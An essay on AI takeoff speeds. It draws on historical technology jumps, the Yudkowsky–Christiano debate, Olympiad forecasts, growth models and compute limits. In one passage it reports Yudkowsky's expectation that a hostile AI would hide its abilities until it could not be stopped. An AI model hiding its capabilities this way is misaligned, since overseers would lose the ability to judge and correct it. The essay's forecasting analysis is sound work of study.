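The largest robust jump of modern times was in the power of explosives per unit of weight, measured relative to TNT. This figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. If the old trend was exponential, with a fourfold gain every thousand years, the bomb came about 5,600 years early. AI Impacts, using more detailed data, estimates about 7,000 years. If the old trend was linear, the bomb came 3 million years early, so the size of the jump depends heavily on the choice of trend. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar.

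*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists several possible reasons for this jump. Fission releases far more concentrated energy than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material. In addition, the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion on developing a bomb soon after physicists realised that one was possible.

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. After their discovery in 1911, the record temperature rose by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists understood the standard theory of 1957 to rule out anything above about 30 kelvins. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, 26 years ahead of the trend. A related material passed 90 kelvins in 1987, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by an average of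 5.7 degrees a year, so the discovery changed the growth rate as well as the level.

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Against an exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along something close to a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The warship trend is a rare recorded case of a real trend reaching the date of its predicted singularity, and as far as Grace could tell, little happened when it did.

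The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. AI Impacts counts it as a jump of 351 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean. Yet aircraft had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed liners reached by 1909, so with enough range it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But planes couldn't cross the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and by then they had been getting faster for sixteen years. The same threshold mechanism applied to tractors and farm horses.

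### Which measures jump?

Most jumps were in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as a ship's size, which are desirable but aren't the product's main purpose. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large jump. If large jumps had been as common in those six as in the whole sample, the chance of finding none would have been about 5 percent.

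This makes sense if people steadily improve what they care about most and improve the rest only when someone has a reason to. For instance, the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired a shell 25 miles high when the previous known record was about one mile. Other armies could perhaps have built one earlier, but they had no reason to, because it was inaccurate and had little military value.

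Famous inventions do not always cause jumps. AI Impacts found that penicillin caused no jump in the trend for syphilis deaths, partly because the previous drug also worked, though it was much worse to take. After the invention of the printing press, the clearest change in book production was in the growth rate, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43. Grace counted a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those it coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a warning that faster progress may follow.

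### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky thinks AI will behave more like fission than like most technologies. His main evidence is human evolution, an argument Scott Alexander summarises in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, but the second led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships. By analogy, one more increase in the size of AI models might have an equally disproportionate effect.

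Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, not for developing technology. Because selection had not favored that ability, a small change could still improve it greatly. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years before opening a sales department. AI companies, by contrast, are always looking for useful abilities, so Christiano expects them to make such a change as soon as they find it.

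Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear reactors either. It selected them for making hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain could also do physics. He concludes that small changes can have very broad effects. A comment under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, adds that if simple changes would make chimpanzees far more capable, simple changes might also make neural networks far more capable.

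Christiano's reply is convincing for abilities that developers already measure and sell, but it is weaker for abilities that nobody has thought of training, and he can't show that no such abilities remain.

Human history also makes the jump look slower than the comparison of brains suggests. People with modern brains lived as foragers for most of the past 300,000 years and built spaceships only after accumulating knowledge over many generations. Language models already learn from that knowledge, so they have had part of this boost.

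We also can't tell from evolution how long the AI version of the step would take. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about seven million years ago, a span equal to 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history since the 1950s is about one year. Alexander, who makes the calculation, calls the comparison forced, and I agree that it shows little beyond how brief such a step could be.

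### A missing insight

Yudkowsky thinks the first transformative AI will probably depend on an idea that present systems lack. He cites the Wright brothers, who did not succeed by enlarging a plane that couldn't fly, and Bitcoin, because nobody had launched a currency a year earlier with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. But Christiano thinks single insights have played a fairly small part in AI so far.

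Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued during the debate that historical averages are the wrong evidence to use. In his view, the power of the first nuclear bomb depended on how fission works, and the power of the first general AI depends on how intelligence works, so the modest effects of the first steam engine are irrelevant to both. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that physicists had a specific reason to expect a jump from fission, because it was entirely new physics. He saw no such reason for AI, so he thought the starting probability of a jump should be well below Sempere's 24 percent, perhaps as low as 5 percent.

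Progress since then has mostly supported Shah's view. In 2021, Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as general only in a "weirdly shallow" way. Large language models have since earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so hard competition mathematics did not need a wholly different kind of AI, though some other ability still might.

### Abilities that work only when complete

Yudkowsky also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation multiplies the number of neutrons by some factor. At a factor of 0.999, fewer than one in ten thousand are left after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, there are 22,000 times as many as at the start. Because a tiny improvement in the design can move the factor from below 1 to above 1, he doesn't accept Christiano's argument that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will give years of warning before AI that is great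 at it.

But how suddenly a chain reaction grows depends on the length of each generation and how far the multiplication factor is above one. At a factor of 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. In a reactor, each generation lasts a fraction of a second. If each round of AI improvement took two months, doubling would take more than a century. A threshold of this kind produces a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are very short or the factor soon rises well above one.

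AI's effects could jump even if its abilities rise smoothly. Yudkowsky expects regulators to keep useful AI out of much of the economy for years. He also expects that an AI with hostile aims would hide its abilities until no one could stop it. If he is right, test scores and economic data might look normal until very late. The record of other technologies, such as ships and explosives, is little help in judging this possibility because those technologies had no ability to deceive people.

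### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If the worse version is almost as valuable and many people are trying, someone will build it first. By this argument, AI that can transform the world in several years should come before AI that can do it in one.

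Slightly worse superconductors did come first, but only by a year. A plane with 90 percent of the range needed to cross the Atlantic was useless for that trip, but shorter-range planes were valuable for other purposes, and anyone who tracked their speed could have predicted the jump. AI that can do most but not all of a job is usually still useful because people can do the rest, so it is more like those planes than like a bomb with too little uranium.

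Competition was weak in several of the large jumps. The *Great Eastern* was largely one engineer's idea, and the businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic. Yudkowsky doubts that competition reliably closes the gaps between rivals, even in crowded fields. He thinks important ideas can remain unknown or unused for years, like the "secrets" that the investor Peter Thiel says great companies depend on. But the gaps between leading AI companies have been small. In July 2025, for example, Google and OpenAI announced that their models had each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

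### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this on the chat service Discord in late 2021. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcripts. They struggled to find anything to bet on, because both expected fairly steady progress for some time. Christiano offered a bet on several years of very fast economic growth before 2045, but admitted that Yudkowsky was unlikely to win it unless the world was about to end.

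Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six very hard problems for school pupils. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Christiano gave AI a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem in any year's contest up to then.

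AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported a certified score of 35 points out of 42 for Google DeepMind's model. Christiano later confirmed that the prediction had come true. Neither Google's nor OpenAI's model solved problem 6, the hardest that year.

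Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so it doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. If the forecasts followed from their theories of takeoff, a reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky a two-thirds chance. But that link was weak, because Christiano wrote in advance that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Christiano still said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, since it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on the slow growth of models.

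The medal was also weak evidence of a jump in ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30. The contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the range where a new ability might have been visible. Epoch AI sees the main advance as reliability, since the models produced five proofs without gaps.

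The results of three successive contests are better evidence about the shape of progress than the medal is. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver. The best AI score was 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, when two Chinese companies announced full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). AI systems gained one problem each year, a slightly worse version came first, and several companies were close together, much as Christiano's theory predicts. But the scores understate the progress from 2024 to 2025. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems took two to three days. A year later, Google's model worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

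Both men thought gold by 2025 unlikely. The result therefore counts more clearly against their dates than against either one's view of the shape.

### Has AI itself jumped?

AI Impacts measured only two AI trends and found no jump of ten years' progress in either. *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that chess ratings rose steadily, with only one jump, of four years' progress, in 2008. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 started the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier image-recognition programs. That trend was uncertain because it was based on just two years of results.

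AlphaGo is a better candidate. The DeepMind program defeated the European Go champion in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Early commentary put it at least ten years ahead of the trend. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best human players in four years, and he was off by only one year. Progress slowed between his prediction and AlphaGo, which made AlphaGo look more sudden. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* also concludes that the longer record of progress should make the victory seem somewhat less sudden. I think a jump of a few years is more likely than one of ten.

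Whether large language models jumped depends on the measure. In the comments on Alexander's essay, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued a trend in how well programs predict text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this trend did not indicate what GPT-3 would be able to do. Harsh scoring rules made some of those abilities look sudden, but Gwern's point is broader because nobody knew how well a model had to predict text to be useful. Christiano answered that sceptics should name a measure they care about, such as revenue or jobs done, and he would forecast gradual change in that too.

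OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that learned to work through a problem at length before answering, was roughly 14 months ahead of the earlier trend, based on capability scores from Ho and colleagues. The score rose by 0.37 in the 19 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. It rose another 0.31 with o1 in December 2024, a gain that took two months but would have taken about 16 at the earlier pace. Because only two models define that pace, the estimate could easily be wrong by several months, but not by enough to reach ten years.

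Ten years of progress is a very demanding standard in a field this fast. By the formula that links these scores to time horizons, o1 could handle tasks about three times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could. The first transatlantic flight multiplied speed by a similar factor, four, but it counts as 351 years of progress because ships had been improving so slowly. At METR's doubling time of about seven months, a ten-year jump from o3's 110 minutes would have produced an AI that could do tasks more than 130 working years long. AI could therefore go through most of a takeoff without any step that AI Impacts would count as even a moderate jump.

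## Why might progress stay exponential?

Large jumps are rare, and many technologies have improved by a roughly constant percentage a year for decades. The usual explanation is that each improvement takes more work than the one before, but people keep putting in enough extra work to offset this. AI progress could continue this way even after machines take over much of the research, if the work they add grows only about as fast as the difficulty of making further improvements.

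### Why the growth rate settles

Charles Jones's research equation shows how the two changes can come into balance without a coincidence. In it, technology, A, grows at the rate δL^λ A^(−β), where L is research effort. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the rate is δL/A, and L triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for AI research. If A more than triples in a year, L/A falls and growth slows. If A grows by less, L/A rises and growth speeds up. Growth therefore settles at a tripling each year, wherever it starts. With other values of λ and β, it settles where A doubles r times for each doubling of L, with r equal to λ/β.

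Suppose a new tool suddenly makes every researcher twice as productive. The growth rate doubles at first, to a pace of ninefold a year. But researchers then reach harder problems sooner, so the rate is only 20 percent above its old value after one year and 6 percent above it after two. In the long run, A stays twice as high as it would have been, about seven and a half months ahead of the old trend. To raise the growth rate permanently, tools would have to keep multiplying researchers' output, on top of the existing growth in effort.

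### Eighteen times the researchers

The best-studied case is Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Doubling every two years meant about 22 doublings in roughly 45 years, so each took about 14 percent more researchers than the last. The industry could find them because its research effort had to grow by less than 7 percent a year.

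Over the same period, research effort doubled only about four times, so r for chip density is about 5. If a technology did its own research, an r of 5 would make its progress accelerate explosively. Moore's law stayed exponential because doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of chip designers. Engineers used each generation of computers to help design the next, but they still had to do the rest of the work themselves.

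Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, objects to calling this "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as it was at the start, so the next doubling adds more than 30 million times as much density as the first did. If that takes 25 times as many researchers, the figure in the early version, each one adds over a million times as much density as a researcher did in 1970. The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't change the main point, because with only as many researchers as it had in 1970, the industry would have fallen below exponential growth long ago.

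### Forecasting technologies from their own past

Chips might be a special case. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It tested six formulas by hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to a technology's data up to a certain year, comparing its forecast with what happened afterwards, and repeating this for other years.

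One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. It forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

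The errors grew quickly for years further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected electricity from home solar panels to cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk. In their model the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. A technology that has had a few bad years isn't expected to catch up, so the forecast starts from the latest price and continues at the old average rate. The expected squared error is then roughly proportional to

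τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The first term comes from new shocks and the second from having the rate slightly wrong. With m = 5, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead. Twenty years ahead they are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from the estimated rate.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies. Costs fell by about 57 percent a year for DNA sequencing, 39 percent for transistors, 10 percent for solar modules and 2 percent for milk. Despite these differences, forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, once the researchers allowed for good and bad years to come in clusters. If growth rates had often drifted or changed abruptly, the long-range errors should have grown faster.

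This is good evidence for constant rates, but only from technologies that did not do their own research. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Beyond about eleven years, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast. Most of the records are also short. Over longer periods, computing has improved faster than exponentially, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of fifty years or less.

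### Time or effort?

Moore's law implies that progress comes with the passing of time, while Wright's law implies that it comes from making things. The two are hard to tell apart in the records because, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out, both hold at once if production grows exponentially while cost falls exponentially. For example, if the total ever produced doubles every three years and cost halves every nine, cost falls by 21 percent with each doubling of that total, as Wright's law requires, and by 7 percent a year, as Moore's law requires. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A follow-up paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that the two laws' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

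Moore's law and Wright's law give different predictions only when production stops growing. If yearly output in this example became constant, the next three doublings of total production would take about 4, 9 and 17 years instead of three years each. Costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law, but more and more slowly under Wright's law. If AI follows Wright's law, steady exponential progress will last only as long as inputs keep growing exponentially.

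### How S-curves add up

A trend can also stay steady while the techniques behind it change. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on DNA sequencing and computing, describes Moore's law as many S-curves on top of one another, each from a different innovation. As one technique approaches its limits, the next takes off.

The sum grows exponentially if the techniques arrive at regular intervals and each one's ceiling is a fixed multiple of the previous one's. In the table, a new logistic curve (with k = 1 per year) reaches its midpoint every five years, and each has ten times the ceiling of the one before. The total includes earlier and later techniques as well as the four shown.

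| Year | Ceiling 10 | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 68 |
| 10 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 682 |
| 15 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 6,822 |

A single technique stalls within ten years, but the total keeps rising tenfold every five years. Annual growth averages 58 percent and varies between about 45 and 72 percent.

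This describes a steady trend but doesn't fully explain it, because the trend depends on new techniques arriving on schedule. If they came every ten years instead of every five, growth would fall to 26 percent a year. In the chip industry, they arrived on schedule partly because companies planned their research around Moore's law and aimed to have the next technique ready in time. Companies also spent more and more to keep up. *The real cost of sequencing* cites "Rock's law", by which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. So the regular supply of S-curves depended on exponentially growing effort.

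### What AI developers put in

The inputs to AI have grown far faster than the chip industry's research effort did. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (as of November 2026) and *Data Insights*. The figure for algorithms is the one Cunningham and colleagues use.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
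| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 3× |

Training compute is growing mainly because of increased spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chips improve 1.5-fold, which together give about fivefold growth, with spending accounting for roughly three-quarters of the doublings. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. By Epoch AI's count, training compute for AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

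Computing power grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Cunningham and colleagues use a ratio of 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, which implies that the index should rise by about 18 points a year. It has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But models without reasoning gained only 6 a year, so multiplying inputs at a constant rate doesn't guarantee a constant gain. Reasoning looks like a new S-curve that sped up progress rather than only sustaining it as an older one flattened.

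Companies can buy more chips each year for as long as investors pay for them, but they can't keep tripling their number of skilled researchers for long. Suppose that research effort has to triple every year to keep algorithms improving threefold, and that a company's staff grows by half. AI then has to double each researcher's output every year, a 32-fold increase over five years, just to keep progress on its old trend. On this view, the several-fold productivity gains that staff report from AI help keep progress exponential and aren't a sign that it is about to outpace the trend.

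### Automation at a constant rate

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe one way automation could supply such a steady gain. They treat AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that has continued for two centuries, through the spinning jenny, electricity and computers, without making growth explode.

In their model, research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Each year machines take over a constant fraction, θ, of the tasks that people still do. Machine work becomes so plentiful that the remaining human tasks set the pace. Research effort then grows exponentially even with a fixed staff, as in the earlier example where machines automated half of the remaining work each year. The growth rate of technology settles at

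g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ)

where g_S is the growth rate of the research staff, g_C is the growth that automation adds, and 1 − φ plays the part of β in the research equation. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is ε, which must be below 1, g_C works out at θ/(1 − ε). With 5 percent of the remaining tasks automated each year and an elasticity of 0.5, automation adds 10 percentage points a year to the growth of research effort. If 1 − φ is 1, technology then improves by 10 percent a year indefinitely, without a single extra researcher.

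If machines instead took over a batch of tasks all at once and then stopped, the level of technology would jump and then grow at its old rate, as with the tool that doubled everyone's productivity. Automating tasks at a constant rate makes growth faster but still constant, and neither case makes growth accelerate indefinitely.

With a fixed staff and an elasticity of 0.5, machines would have to take over about 42 percent of the remaining tasks each year for AI research effort to triple annually. People would do 6 percent of the original tasks after five years and 0.4 percent after ten. Progress would continue at the same exponential rate even as nearly all AI research passed from people to machines.

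Growth stays exponential in the model only if some tasks still need humans. If machines can do every research task and φ is above zero, Aghion and colleagues find that growth becomes infinite at a finite date. If tasks substitute for one another more easily, growth can explode without full automation. They argue for an elasticity of substitution below 1 partly from the history of computing. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not sped up, presumably because output depends on many things that faster arithmetic can't supply.

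### Is a constant rate a knife-edge?

This model assumes that machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, but doesn't explain why they would. If the fraction rose from 42 to 60 percent, research effort would grow more than sixfold a year instead of threefold, and technology would soon grow faster too. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model of the wider economy, automation gives balanced growth only if machines don't also get better at tasks they already do, or if the two kinds of progress offset each other exactly. They call the second condition "knife-edge", though they cite other work in which something like it arises naturally. There is also little evidence on the path automation has followed. Jones and Tonetti point out that economists have done far more to model automation than to measure its contribution to growth.

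The objection is weaker against Jones's research equation, in which growth settles at a constant rate for any β above zero, as long as research effort grows exponentially. A constant growth rate requires finely tuned parameter values only if the human research staff is fixed or absent. Observed exponential growth has also only ever been approximate, but the 53 technologies stayed close enough to their exponential trends for useful forecasts ten or twenty years ahead.

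The question then becomes why effort should grow at a constant rate. The chip industry had a shared schedule, so companies that fell behind had a reason to spend more, and those on schedule had less reason to race ahead. AI companies have no such schedule, and each gains by going faster than its rivals. Their inputs have also grown much less steadily. The computing power of AI chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since.

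### When AI labour outgrows human staff

A more serious problem is that AI labour can grow much faster than human research staff. The chip industry took about 45 years to multiply its research effort by 18. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. At that pace, it would grow 18-fold in a little over four months. If research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the research, progress becomes faster than exponential.

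Such spending is an imperfect measure of research, because it measures how much the agents run, not what they discover. It also can't keep doubling every month, since agents need chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. That is still faster than the threefold growth in research inputs so far, so if agents can do the whole job, a steeper exponential seems more likely than an unchanged one. If they can't, the model of Aghion and colleagues applies, and running more agents on tasks that machines already do adds little. Progress then depends on how quickly agents learn the remaining tasks.

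Adding researchers may also help less as the workforce grows. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by its head of economics, Philip Trammell, that standard models overstate the value of a large research workforce. These models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. But someone has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results, and some steps have to wait for others. Trammell concludes that these limits could delay a singularity or even prevent one.

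We also don't know how quickly ideas would get harder for an AI to find. Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute, which might not hold back an AI that can absorb far more of what is known. The other is that earlier researchers have already made the easiest discoveries. Aghion and colleagues compare AI to a better fisherman, who helps with the first problem but doesn't change "what is in the pond".

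Steady growth is possible even if AI does all the research. Suppose AI researchers run on a constant share of the world's chips, the computing power of those chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and better software lets the same chips run more researchers. If r is below 1, software efficiency eventually grows at a constant rate, equal to r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of the chips' computing power, with both rates measured in doublings per year.

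| r | Long-run growth in software efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.8× |
| 0.5 | 2.5× |
| 0.55 | 3.1× |
| 0.7 | 8.5× |
| 0.9 | about 3,800× |
| 1 or more | no constant rate |

If r is about 0.55, fully automated research would keep software improving at almost exactly today's threefold pace. Eth and Davidson put r between 0.5 and 2 with chips held fixed, so only values near the bottom of their range would leave the trend unchanged. Scarce experiments or poor coordination could push r that low, but even an r of 0.7 would make progress much faster than it is now, though still exponential.

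## Why might progress end in a slow tail?

Steady exponential progress needs inputs that keep multiplying, and AI developers cannot keep increasing theirs at the present rate for many more years. If money or computing power grows more slowly, AI will probably improve more slowly too. Progress could also slow down because the last tasks are much harder than the earlier ones, or because people take decades to put capable AI to use.

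### Money, chips, power and data

Anthropic now spends nearly $40 billion a year on computing. If that grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports, it would reach about $10 trillion in four years, roughly a third of the present output of the United States. Spending growth must therefore slow before 2030, unless AI has made the economy far larger by then. OpenAI's plans already imply slightly slower growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites an internal forecast that the company's data centres will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Twelve gigawatts would mean growth of 2.5 times a year, down from 3 times. Computing power would grow faster, because newer chips do more work per watt.

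The supply of chips is a tighter limit on AI progress than it appears. The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, while the world's total AI computing power grew only 2.6-fold in the past year. At those rates, the largest training run's share of the total nearly doubles each year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the total in 2025, so developers still have some room to grow, but the three companies' share can double only about twice before it reaches 100 percent.

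In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. It expected electric power to be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second. It estimated that a single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Much larger runs would require spreading the training over several regions or planning new power stations three to five years ahead. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations around the end of 2028, so growth would have to slow a little before 2030.

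Larger data centres also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus site, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the usual build time for a site of more than a gigawatt at one to three years. With build times that long, a company has to commit the money before it knows how well the models from its previous site will sell. The largest site today, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Unless another site reaches that level sooner, the doubling time will lengthen to about eleven months.

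Developers may also run short of text. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, argues that there may already be too little for models trained with the computing power of 2026, and that the shortage will probably be severe by 2028 to 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that developers can overcome the problem by also training on images, video and model-generated data. Model-generated data is most useful where a computer can check it, as with programs and proofs, so a shortage of human writing would slow progress more in fields where such checks are harder.

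None of these limits is fixed at a known level. In November 2026, Epoch AI still expected the growth of training compute and costs to continue through 2030. Forecasts of a slowdown have also been reversed before. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one such reversal. Its author had expected AI to improve a bit more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but came to expect faster improvement, partly because developers were about to use much more computing power for training.

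### What less computing power would do to the dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, a longer horizon requires more effective compute. Algorithms improve according to Jones's research equation, with computing power for experiments as the only research input. A slowdown in computing power therefore hurts twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. The result is a simple rule:

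growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

Here c is a constant estimated from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. If computing power grows at half its former rate, the horizon also grows at half its former rate.

If spending follows OpenAI's own forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, the rule implies that AI with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-month task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI with an 80 percent chance is delayed by seven years. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

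The rule also implies that much of the present pace depends on rising spending. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, so if it stopped growing, a horizon that used to double every seven months would take about 28 months to double.

To test the model, Whitfill and his co-authors looked at two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use nearly the same algorithms and differ only in size. Horizon rose with computing power along a fairly straight line on logarithmic axes, over about four powers of ten, though the line flattened slightly at the top. When they included that flattening in the forecast, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

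The exact dates already look too late. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, more than twice what doubling every seven months from o3 would have given. The assumption that only computing power limits research is a deeper problem. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a software explosion from the start, so its forecast applies only if AI researchers can't make up for scarce chips with better ideas. Some of that substitution is already visible. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing much faster than its AI computing power. Demand for that capacity appears to be growing even faster.

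This sort of slowdown would also leave progress exponential, but at a lower rate. It would be a slow tail in the sense most people care about only if it began before AI could do the work they are waiting for. If AI takes over most AI research by 2028, limits that begin to slow progress in 2029 will affect a very different industry.

### When 99 percent is a poor score

An AI that is right most of the time can make a job look closer to automation than it is, because small error rates compound over many steps. If every step must be right, an AI that gets 99 percent of steps right completes a 100-step job only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

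| Chance of getting one step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in an AI's error rate per step lets it do jobs ten times as long with the same reliability. If that error rate halves every seven months, the length of job the AI can complete with 50 percent reliability doubles every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. But progress looks very slow to someone who needs one particular job done almost without fail. If the AI starts with a 50 percent success rate on that job, it takes about three and a half years to reach 99 percent and about seven and a half to reach 99.99 percent.

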